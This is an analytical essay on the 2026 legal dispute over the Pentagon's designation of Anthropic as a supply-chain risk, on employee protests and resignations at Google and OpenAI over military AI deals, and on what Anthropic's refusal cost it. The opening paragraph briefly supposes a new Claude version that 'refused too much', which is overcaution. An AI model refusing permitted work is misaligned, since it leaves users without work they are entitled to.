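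Anthropic argued that it has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority's argument is better than the one in Michael's memorandum, because a military that relies on AI needs new models, but it leaves out the Pentagon's own testing. If a new version of Claude refused too much, the Pentagon could decline to install it and keep the old one while looking for a replacement.

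The majority was also more forgiving about procedure. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" with Anthropic, since the alternative was to examine every possible use of Claude by every main contractor. It held that urgency allowed the Pentagon to act first and hear Anthropic afterwards. It also found any mistake about notice harmless, because the Pentagon sent its reasons on 19 March, received a reply and refused on 3 June to change its decision. Anthropic could fairly object that an official who has already announced a decision as final is unlikely to reverse it.

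Both rulings can be right about what the statutes mean. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, which it considered narrower than the 2018 Act.

### Was it the refusal or the criticism?

The two courts' rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Katsas agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, and that the designation harmed the company. But he found that the advocacy had not caused the designation.

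Katsas's evidence was the order of events, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract in July 2025 even though the company had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and it kept negotiating after Amodei called for safeguards on AI weapons in January 2026. Hegseth acted only after Anthropic rejected the "all lawful uses" term. Katsas conceded that Hegseth's post contained "pungent statements", but thought it was mainly about the access Anthropic had refused to give.

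The Pentagon had tolerated years of criticism from Anthropic, as Judge Katsas observed, and years of restrictions, as Judge Lin observed. Amodei then refused the contract term and criticised the government in the same public statement, and Hegseth responded a day later. The timing therefore cannot show whether Hegseth was punishing the refusal or the criticism.

The courts were also judging different measures. Katsas considered only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is an understandable response to failed negotiations with a supplier. Lin also had to consider an order that the Treasury and every other civilian agency drop Claude, and another that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. A wish to make an example of the company explains those two orders better than a disagreement over military contract terms does.

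### Henderson's dissent

At the hearing in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her dissent, she concluded that the 2018 Act did not authorise the designation, so she did not need to decide the free speech question.

Henderson inferred that by "manipulate" Congress meant intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, because the same list includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow. She wrote that the law was not meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

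A reasonable textual reply is that Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item in the list. In 2018 it also wrote "any person" and "manipulate" when it could have copied "an adversary" and "subvert" from the older statute.

The consequences of the majority's reading support Henderson's position. Under that reading, every developer that trains a model to refuse something manipulates its function. OpenAI says it has full discretion over the filters it runs on its own cloud, so it could deny the Pentagon a function more quickly than Anthropic could. A defence secretary would still have to find that excluding OpenAI was necessary for national security, but the majority did not examine that finding very strictly in Anthropic's case. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated" a threat.

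Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own statements about the law describe different threats. He accepts that such statements do not settle what a statute means, but they are more useful than usual here because "manipulate" can mean anything from fraud to ordinary handling.

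### How far the government may go

Neither court questioned the Pentagon's freedom to buy its AI elsewhere. Lin called it undisputed, and her injunction does not stop the government from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit held that the First Amendment does not oblige the Pentagon to keep a contract it considers a security risk. Thayer, who backed the government in the Washington case, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier that takes the business and keeps control over lawful military uses.

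What remains in dispute is how much more than the contract a company can lose.

| Measure | California ruling | D.C. Circuit ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing another supplier | Allowed | Allowed |
| Excluding Claude from national security systems under section 3252 | Unlawful | Outside the case, but "no quarrel" with California |
| Excluding Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 Act | Outside the case | Lawful |
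| Ordering all federal agencies to stop using Claude | Unlawful for agencies to carry out | Outside the case |
| Barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Unlawful, as the government conceded | Outside the case |

Together, the rulings keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work on those systems. Contractors can use it for everything else, and civilian agencies can buy it. Lin's ruling therefore protects most of Anthropic's business but does not restore the Pentagon as a customer.

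The D.C. Circuit's ruling is probably the more important one for other suppliers. Losing a contract is an ordinary commercial risk that a company can weigh against its principles. A designation also shuts the company out of other firms' Pentagon work, and every customer learns that the government considers the product dangerous. Jones (2026) reported in *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* that the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, expressed concern on the day of the ruling.

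### The petition for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even where nobody has shown hostility or a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also repeated the complaint about notice and argued that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and with Lin's ruling. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic warned that American companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

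A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Employees of OpenAI and Google had filed a brief supporting Anthropic earlier that year.

The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Those cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but three is a small number to base a forecast on.

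In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 Act remains in force. If the full court adopted Henderson's reading, it could strike down the designation without ruling on free speech. If it refuses to rehear the case, Anthropic can turn to the Supreme Court. In April, the government appealed Lin's temporary order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Bot Mutiny cites a WIRED report that both cases could face years of appeals.

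### The case for legislating the limits

In these appeals, the courts are deciding what Hegseth can do to a supplier that says no, not whether the Pentagon may profile Americans with AI or let a model choose whom to kill. Even if Anthropic won on every point, the Pentagon could lawfully analyse the same purchased location data with a competitor's model.

The main reason to want Congress to set the limits is that a statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, including one it had built itself. It would also answer the strongest objection to Anthropic's position, that nobody elected Amodei. Anthropic would presumably welcome a statute, because Amodei justified the ban on surveillance by arguing that the law had not caught up with the technology. People who think Hegseth was right to reject a company's restrictions can support legislation too, since their complaint was about who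 imposed the limits.

A statutory ban would also narrow the "any lawful use" contracts that other companies have signed, without anyone having to renegotiate them. If Congress prohibited the profiling of Americans from purchased data, that use would no longer be lawful, so the contracts would not cover it. Hegseth's January order to include "any lawful use" clauses is only an internal Pentagon instruction, so a later secretary could withdraw it, and it does not bind civilian agencies.

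Legislation has drawbacks, however. Congress is slow and might write exceptions broad enough to permit most of what worries Anthropic. Violations of a ban on secret surveillance would be hard to detect, whoever wrote the ban. Definitions also become outdated. Congress passed the 2018 Act before anyone sold models like Claude, and two judges have now applied the word "manipulate" to safety training, which few legislators can have had in mind.

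A statute would not make company policies unnecessary either. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that current models are too unreliable to run them. A developer usually discovers such problems before legislators do, and it can change its terms in a day. It makes more sense for Congress to settle the political questions, such as what the government may do with data about its own citizens, and for suppliers to remain free to warn that a product is not fit for a particular job.

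That freedom depends partly on the supply-chain statutes, which Congress could also amend. It could resolve the disagreement between Katsas and Henderson by stating that a restriction a supplier openly writes into its contract is not a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon could still drop such a supplier under ordinary procurement rules. Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, and section 3252 came from one, so the 2027 act would be a natural place for both changes. But Congress could just as easily use it to side with Hegseth and require every AI supplier to accept all lawful uses.

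## 2026: employee protest and the claim to a right to refuse

While the courts considered what the Pentagon could do to Anthropic, employees of Google and OpenAI tried to stop their companies from accepting the terms Anthropic had refused. They signed letters, filed a court brief and lobbied executives, and a few resigned. Both companies signed with the Pentagon anyway. Staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have since turned to a union in London, hoping among other things to win a right to refuse work on moral grounds.

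### The letters and the court brief

Google and OpenAI employees were signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" on 26 February, the day before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use the companies' models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. By that evening the letter had more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reported that the total later approached 1,000.

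The signatories thought the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. If both held to the same limits, neither would lose the work to the other. But xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms three days before the letter appeared, and OpenAI reached a deal the day after. The letter's demand was also narrow enough for OpenAI to say it had complied, since it claimed to have kept both red lines.

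OpenAI's deal caused dissent among its staff and a customer boycott. Altman apologised for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal, as Nolan reported, and negotiated the 2 March amendment on surveillance. The amendment was probably the most concrete result of protest that year, although nobody can say how much was due to employees and how much to customers.

On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief in its support. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). The most senior signatory was Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. The employees signed in a personal capacity. Microsoft also filed a brief, but Google did not.

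The New York Times reported on 18 March that some Pentagon officials were already reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Project Maven, and that the brief added to their concern that it might back out again. This is a form of pressure, but it may not have helped the staff. A supplier that needs to reassure a customer has a reason to accept terms that prevent it from backing out, and the agreement Google signed denies it any veto.

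On 27 April, more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, wrote to Sundar Pichai. They asked for more than the earlier signatories had. According to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026), they wanted Google to reject all classified work, because nobody outside a classified network can see what happens on it. Google had proposed contract language on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the organisers considered it unenforceable.

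The deal became public the next day. The letter went on to collect about 1,000 signatures, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan, but Google did not reconsider. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. The researcher said many colleagues still didn't know about the deal, because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating or had signed.

Google responded publicly in April through a spokesperson, Jenn Crider, whose statement to the New York Times appears in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Crider said Google was proud to support national security alongside other leading AI companies and remained committed to the "consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. This is close to what the staff wanted to hear, but it describes a consensus rather than the binding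 limit they had asked for.

### Where one employee's campaign stopped

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent about two months trying to prevent the deal from inside the company. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) records in unusual detail whom an employee can approach and what happens next.

Turner started in February with a different complaint, about Google's sales of cloud services to US immigration agencies. Dean suggested emailing Pichai, Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud, and Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind. None of them replied. After the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic became public, Turner posted in a DeepMind discussion channel, where more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He approached some of them privately and within a day or two had about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind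 and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reports more than 100 signatures, citing the New York Times.

Turner also sent memos to Google's lawyers, suggesting that the company support Anthropic in court. He sent another memo to senior managers, who kept assuring him that Google would never accept "all lawful use". He argued that it probably would, but did not persuade them.

Turner's main hope was Dean. He reasoned that Google could easily replace a hundred ordinary research engineers but would struggle to replace a few stars. He also thought a group of senior objectors would be more fragile than a single person Google could not do without, because Pichai could offer some of the group retention bonuses until it fell apart. Dean had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, so Turner thought Dean was already committed to leaving if Google signed.

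Turner used his holidays to write a 25-page proposal in case Pichai asked what it would take to keep Dean. It contained contract language and a plan for a seven-member review body, appointed by the chief scientist, with two seats for Google Cloud. The body could only advise, and could delay a deal by at most ten days. But if executives overrode it, the company would have to disclose that to its AI staff in a yearly report. Executives would also have to give notice and reveal any breaches the body had found before they could dissolve it.

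Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that he head the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April, Turner messaged Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They passed him to their subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Turner went back to the senior staff, told them a deal could come at any time and offered to fly to London to answer questions. They never replied, and Turner learned from a Signal group that Google had signed the deal.

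Google has not published its account, and Turner does not reveal what Dean said at lunch. Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because he thinks such a threat would have produced at least one binding limit in the contract. But Dean may have pressed Pichai hard and lost. Turner also concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected the terms Turner wanted, so the best he could have achieved was for Google to walk away.

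Still, the account shows how little an employee can do without a formal procedure. People were mostly polite to Turner, and the chief executive of his laboratory asked for a review of his proposal. But nobody had to complete the review before Google signed, or to tell him the result.

Turner acknowledges that Google's ethics review could still be effective, since it was apparently the reason the company left the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest. The contest had a stated purpose, so reviewers could object to it. They have no particular use to assess when a customer buys a model for any lawful use.

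### Three resignations

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI since November 2024, resigned in March over its Pentagon deal. She said surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She was objecting at least partly to the haste of the deal, which OpenAI had agreed within hours of Anthropic's deadline.

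Turner left Google on 9 June without another job. In a shorter article, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he concludes that society cannot rely on ethical people inside companies to stand firm. He wants binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. He knew of only one other person who had left over the deal by then, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system.

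Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned in October. She had joined in 2023 to work on AI for managing electricity grids, and began to doubt the company when she learned about its Nimbus contract with Israel. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. She objected to helping to kill people, but also wrote to colleagues that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would do more harm than good. A different contract probably wouldn't have kept her at Google, though it might have kept Kalinowski at OpenAI.

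Dean left Google in August, the same month Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman. Turner praised Dean for honouring his pledge but admitted that no public information connects the departure to the Pentagon. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, suggests other reasons why senior people were leaving.

### Why 2018 worked and 2026 did not

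| | Project Maven, 2018 | Gemini on classified networks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 4,000 | More than 600 before the deal, about 1,000 after it |
| Share of staff | About 5% of Google's full-time staff | 0.3% to 0.5% of Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees |
| Internal channels | Company-wide mailing lists and an internal social network | Many lists closed; smaller discussion channels and outside apps such as Signal |
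| Job market | AI specialists scarce and well treated | Layoffs across the industry, but leading researchers still scarce |
| Rivals' conduct | No competitor had suffered for refusing such work | OpenAI and xAI had signed, and the Pentagon had punished Anthropic |
| Result | Google let the contract lapse | Google signed and kept the deal |

Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, blames layoffs and the loss of internal channels for the weaker protest. Both explanations are plausible, but in July 2026 union leaders gave Pichai a petition for protection against layoffs with 4,500 signatures, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). That is more people than signed over Maven, so Google's workers could still organise on a large scale, and fear for their jobs did not stop them from signing. Criticising a contract with the US government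 may feel riskier, and the petition had unions behind it, but it also seems likely that fewer employees knew or cared about the Pentagon deal.

The job market explains even less at DeepMind. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company has not laid anyone off in years and worries about losing researchers. If scarcity alone gave workers power, DeepMind's staff should have been among the most powerful in the industry.

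Timing may have mattered more. In 2018, employees had months to collect signatures, argue with executives and resign before Google had to decide on a renewal. In 2026, the largest internal letter reached Pichai the day before the deal became public. Google could stay silent until it had signed, and by then the protesters were asking it to break an agreement.

The biggest change was probably in the consequences of refusing. The Pentagon let Google leave Maven without punishing it, but by April 2026 Google had seen what Hegseth did to Anthropic. Google could also point out that several competitors had accepted similar terms. Turner thinks fear of the Trump administration partly explains why senior people inside and outside Google stayed quiet. Fear cannot be the whole explanation, because Google's staff had failed to stop Nimbus two years earlier, when the US government was not threatening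 anyone for refusing.

### What the law protects today

Google has agreed to help adjust Gemini's filters at the government's request. Suppose Google asks an engineer to loosen a filter so that the Pentagon can do something lawful, and the engineer declines.

In the United States, most employment is "at will", so Google could normally dismiss the engineer. California forbids employers to punish someone for refusing to break the law, but this does not protect an engineer who refuses a legal task. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to accommodate a religious objection unless doing so would substantially burden the business. A Quaker engineer might therefore be entitled to different work, but an engineer who is not a pacifist and distrusts this particular contract probably would not be.

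If the engineer protests with colleagues, the National Labor Relations Act offers some protection, even without a union. But the Act covers employees who act together over their own working conditions, and it excludes managers. A campaign against a customer may not qualify, though a demand for the right to decline certain tasks is more likely to. Employees who occupy an office, as some did at Google in 2024, can lose the protection even if their demand qualifies.

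Leaking is riskier still. A federal statute protects employees of defence contractors who report serious wrongdoing connected with a contract, such as a violation of law or a specific danger to public safety. The protection applies only to reports made to certain recipients, including members of Congress, inspectors general and responsible managers. It doesn't cover leaks to newspapers, and giving them classified documents can be a crime. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but its definition of such risks excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

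British employees have somewhat more protection. Once they have worked for an employer for two years, or six months from January 2027, the employer needs a fair reason to dismiss them. Refusing a lawful and reasonable instruction can be such a reason, but a tribunal would look at how the employer handled the refusal. The Equality Act 2010 protects serious philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones, so a secular pacifist would have a better case in London than in California. It is less clear whether the law would protect an objection to one military customer.

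British whistleblower law applies from the first day of employment, and a contract cannot override it. It protects disclosures in the public interest about matters such as crimes, breaches of legal obligations and dangers to health or safety, with stricter conditions for going to the press. A clause in DeepMind researchers' contracts forbids them for life from sharing negative opinions about the company, as Liguori revealed when she left. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported growing frustration with such restrictions in November. A DeepMind researcher could report a crime despite the clause, but could not safely rely on whistleblower law to say that Google's military work is immoral. According to Steinhorn, the company is now looking to amend the clause, including for people who have already signed it.

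Whistleblower laws protect employees who report wrongdoing, but those employees mostly still have to perform their lawful duties. A right to refuse would protect employees who have nothing illegal to report but do not want to do the work. This difference matters especially under "any lawful use" contracts, because the uses that worry staff most, such as profiling people from purchased data, may well be legal.

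### The union campaign at DeepMind

The campaign in London began in February 2025, after Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance. In May 2026, DeepMind employees in the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted 98% in favor of seeking recognition, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Fortune (2026) pointed out that only union members took part and that DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted.

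Members of the campaign to unionise Google DeepMind's UK staff want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the abandoned pledge and create an independent ethics body. They also want an "individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds" (Alliance News, *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*, 2026).

Unlike the other demands, the last is one Google could grant while keeping every contract. It would have to give objectors other work and not hold the refusal against them. Microsoft's "talent mobility" of 2018 offered employees help finding another job in the company, whereas this right would let them decline a project and keep their current job.

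Under British law, a union that wants to force an unwilling employer to recognise it must first write to the employer, which has ten working days to respond. The CWU and another union, Unite, asked for recognition on 5 May. On 19 May, Google declined but offered talks through Acas, the public conciliation service. John Chadfield of the CWU said management had treated the talks as an "administrative box-ticking exercise". Tom Hewett, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, said the company had acted in good faith and listened both to staff who wanted a union and to those who did not.

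If talks fail, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), a government body. The two unions did so on 12 November. The CAC checks whether they have enough support among the workers concerned for the application to proceed. If the sides disagree about who those workers are, it also defines the "bargaining unit", the group the union would represent. This can take time. In a separate case involving the Wikimedia Foundation's UK staff, the CAC scheduled a hearing on that question alone and allowed about three weeks for its decision, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026).

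The CAC can then order a ballot. If more people vote yes than no, the employer must recognise the unions. The law also used to require yes votes from at least 40% of the whole bargaining unit, but the Employment Rights Act 2025 provided for removing that requirement. The organisers would still like more than half of the staff to vote.

In early December, DeepMind's employees expected a ballot in the coming months, but no date was public. Published figures for the size of the group differed, with Bot Mutiny putting it at about 1,000 people in product-focused roles and Steinhorn at 1,200. Google had agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices under a new workplace access law, according to Stan (2026) in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*.

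Winning the ballot would not give staff a right to refuse. An employer that recognises a union under this procedure only has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, unless the two sides agree to cover more. Google followed that wording in May when it declined to "bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", as Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* reported. The company now argues that contracts and technologies are outside the scope of bargaining. It appears to be right about what the law requires, so staff would have to use their bargaining power to get contracts and technologies onto the agenda.

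A strike is one source of that power, though Liguori told Steinhorn that the staff were not close to one. British unions can lawfully call strikes only over trade disputes, which concern matters such as terms of employment. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), broadcasting staff threatened to stop the FA Cup final from reaching viewers in apartheid South Africa, and the Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. But one of the judges, Lord Denning, suggested that it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. A right to refuse is a term of that kind, so it may be a safer legal basis for a strike than a demand to drop the Pentagon as a customer. However, a House of Lords judge later doubted that a union could turn a political dispute into a trade dispute this way.

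### What counts as contributing?

If Google did grant the right, it would have to define what an employee may refuse. Health workers in Britain have a comparable right under the Abortion Act 1967, which lets people with a conscientious objection decline to participate in abortions except in emergencies. Two midwives in Glasgow argued that this also covered supervising and supporting staff who took part in abortions. In 2014, the Supreme Court disagreed and limited the right to hands-on participation.

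A similar definition would have worked fairly well for Maven, where particular engineers built software for drone footage. It fits Gemini badly because most DeepMind researchers improve a general model that schoolchildren and armies both use, and no one asks them to do anything military. A narrow right would cover the engineer who loosens a filter for the Pentagon, or the team that installs Gemini on a classified network, but not the researcher who makes the model better at analysing images. A broad right would cover that researcher too, but it would let them decline the main part of their job.

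According to Steinhorn's summary, the DeepMind organisers want to be able to withdraw from work on technology that "may enable" governments to kill civilians indiscriminately or to conduct surveillance. Read literally, this wording could include Gemini. Google could hardly accept such a clause, but it could agree to a list of refusable tasks, such as work for a named military customer or changes to safeguards that a government has requested. Staff would also need to know who their work is for, and Google did not tell them this in April.

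### The case against letting staff decide

Nobody knows how many AI workers share the protesters' views. The best-known surveys are now mainly of historical interest. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons but objected less to other military work, particularly logistics. In a 2020 survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, most of the American AI professionals polled felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects.

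Both surveys predate ChatGPT, the war in Gaza and the dispute over Anthropic. They suggest AI workers objected to particular uses more than to the military as a customer, and this may still be true. Turner signed the April letter but thought refusing all classified work was the wrong limit to set.

The low number of signatures weakens the case for giving staff a veto. About 1,000 people signed the letter, so more than 99% of Alphabet's employees did not. Some of them were afraid or had not heard of the letter, but others presumably support the military or think the decision is not theirs. Several Google employees who worked on the drone-swarm bid were disappointed when the company withdrew.

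The argument from democracy applies to employees at least as much as to chief executives. Voters did not choose DeepMind's researchers, many of whom live in London and cannot vote in American elections. Altman said in March that it is "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Customers also need to know that a supplier will keep its promises, as the Pentagon's lingering distrust over Maven shows.

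These objections are much weaker against an individual right to refuse. An engineer who declines a task makes no decision for the government or for colleagues, and the company can ask someone else. For most contracts, the right would do little more than inconvenience Google. It could still become a veto if only a few specialists could do a task and all of them refused. But those specialists can already resign, as Turner and Liguori did, so the right would mainly let them refuse without giving up their jobs.

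A right to refuse also has a less obvious drawback for the protesters. If everyone with doubts about military work can move to another project, the people who remain are those least likely to notice a problem or raise it. Turner's proposed review body would have dealt with this better, because it would have examined deals before they were signed and made it awkward for executives to ignore the result. Executives would still have made the final decision, so most of the objections to a staff veto would not have applied.

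## What refusing cost, and who did the work instead

Many people think it is pointless for a company to refuse a contract because the customer can often find another supplier, just as a manager can usually find someone else to do a task that an engineer declines. On this view, the work goes ahead anyway, perhaps under a supplier with fewer scruples, and the company that refused has only lost money.

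In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job working on them. If George declines, a keener rival will take the job. Williams used the case to argue that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, whatever others would do in their place. That may be reason enough to refuse for a company that only wants to stay out of war. But Amodei also wanted to keep the government from profiling Americans, so it mattered to him who replaced Anthropic and on what terms.

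A refusal can stop the use, delay it, make it more expensive, or change the terms that other suppliers get.

### Who took over

Google announced in June 2018 that it would leave Project Maven but kept working on it until March 2019, so the Pentagon had nine months to find other suppliers. In December 2019, Business Insider reported that Palantir had taken over the work. Google's departure did not stop the project, and there is little sign that it caused much delay.

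Maven's use changed in the opposite direction from what the protesters wanted, as it grew from a tool for labelling drone footage into a system that combines many kinds of intelligence. In February 2024, an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that its algorithms had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. In May 2024, the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the system, and a year later it raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion.

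The Pentagon had replacements for Anthropic almost immediately. xAI signed four days before Hegseth's deadline, OpenAI agreed within hours of it, and eight companies had terms for classified networks by 1 May. Moving the work took longer. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon announced in mid-June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Those workflows may account for less than two-thirds of the work, because the Pentagon probably moved the easiest ones first.

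Most of this disruption came from the government's ban rather than Anthropic's refusal. Anthropic was willing to keep supplying Claude for everything except two uses, and the Pentagon denied wanting either. Trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the government's measures had left "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Some of their members had to re-engineer products that contained Claude. It is secret whether the Pentagon now uses another company's model for the two purposes Anthropic refused, so outsiders can't tell whether the refusal prevented anything.

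The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved its archive of phone calls out of the Netherlands in early August 2025, within days of the first article and about seven weeks before Microsoft disabled the storage. If the archive went to Amazon, as the unit reportedly planned, and the Nimbus contract covers it, Amazon has less power to object than Microsoft had.

In all three cases, the customer had some warning. Google served out its contract, Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the press alerted Unit 8200. A supplier that leaves responsibly gives its customer time to prepare, but that preparation removes most of the delay a refusal could cause.

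The smaller cases are similar. When IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited face recognition in 2020, American police could still buy it from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI. After Google withdrew from the drone-swarm contest, the Pentagon still had other successful entries, including some that involved OpenAI. Axon's Taser drone is the best example of a refusal that stopped a project, at least for a while, because no rival could easily take over a project built around Axon's own weapon.

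### Did other suppliers get better terms?

Anthropic's refusal probably improved OpenAI's contract. Anthropic had made the surveillance of Americans a public issue, and customers could compare the two companies. Within three days, Altman had negotiated the amendment on purchased data.

The improvement did not carry over to Google's April agreement, which was weaker. Legal experts told Nolan that it appeared to be the most permissive of these contracts so far. By then, the Pentagon had several suppliers and needed each of them less.

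In June, the Pentagon announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". Using several suppliers is sensible for any large buyer, but the next company to refuse will have less bargaining power than Anthropic did. Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic also gave other suppliers a reason to accept worse terms. The argument that a rival will replace any company that refuses is therefore partly self-fulfilling, because a company that expects its rivals to sign has more reason to sign too.

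### What Anthropic lost and earned

The agreement that Hegseth cancelled was worth up to $200 million over two years. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that Anthropic forecast much larger losses if the designation and all the related restrictions stood.

The table below shows these figures alongside Anthropic's revenue. The revenue figures come from Fortune (2026), for the first half of the year, and from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The June customer count comes from PitchBook (2026), an investment-data firm, and the February count comes from Anthropic.

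| | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled Pentagon agreement | Up to $200 million over two years | Ceiling, not guaranteed income |
| Loss of revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients | 50–100% | Anthropic's forecast |
| Loss of total revenue in 2026 | "multiple billions of dollars" | Anthropic's forecast |
| Revenue, January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | Actual |
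| Revenue, April to June 2026 | More than $11.5 billion | Actual, preliminary |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | Actual |
| Customers paying over $1 million a year | More than 500 in February, more than 1,000 in June | Actual |

At its maximum value, the Pentagon agreement was worth only slightly more than one day of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) puts revenue for the first nine months at $33.24 billion, about 1,200% more than a year earlier. Anthropic had expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, and the actual figure was higher.

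These figures don't show that the larger forecasts were wrong, because those forecasts assumed that the government could keep Anthropic out of all federal agencies and away from all defence contractors, and Judge Lin blocked most of those measures on 26 March, four weeks after they began. By then, though, more than 100 corporate customers had told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract had switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration.

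The figures don't show that refusing made Anthropic rich, either. Fortune links its growth to professionals who use Claude for tasks such as coding, and most of them would presumably have used it anyway. Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute. Quarter-on-quarter revenue growth slowed from roughly 140% to 50% in the third quarter, and the company returned to an operating loss. Its net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, which is far too large for a lost Pentagon contract to explain.

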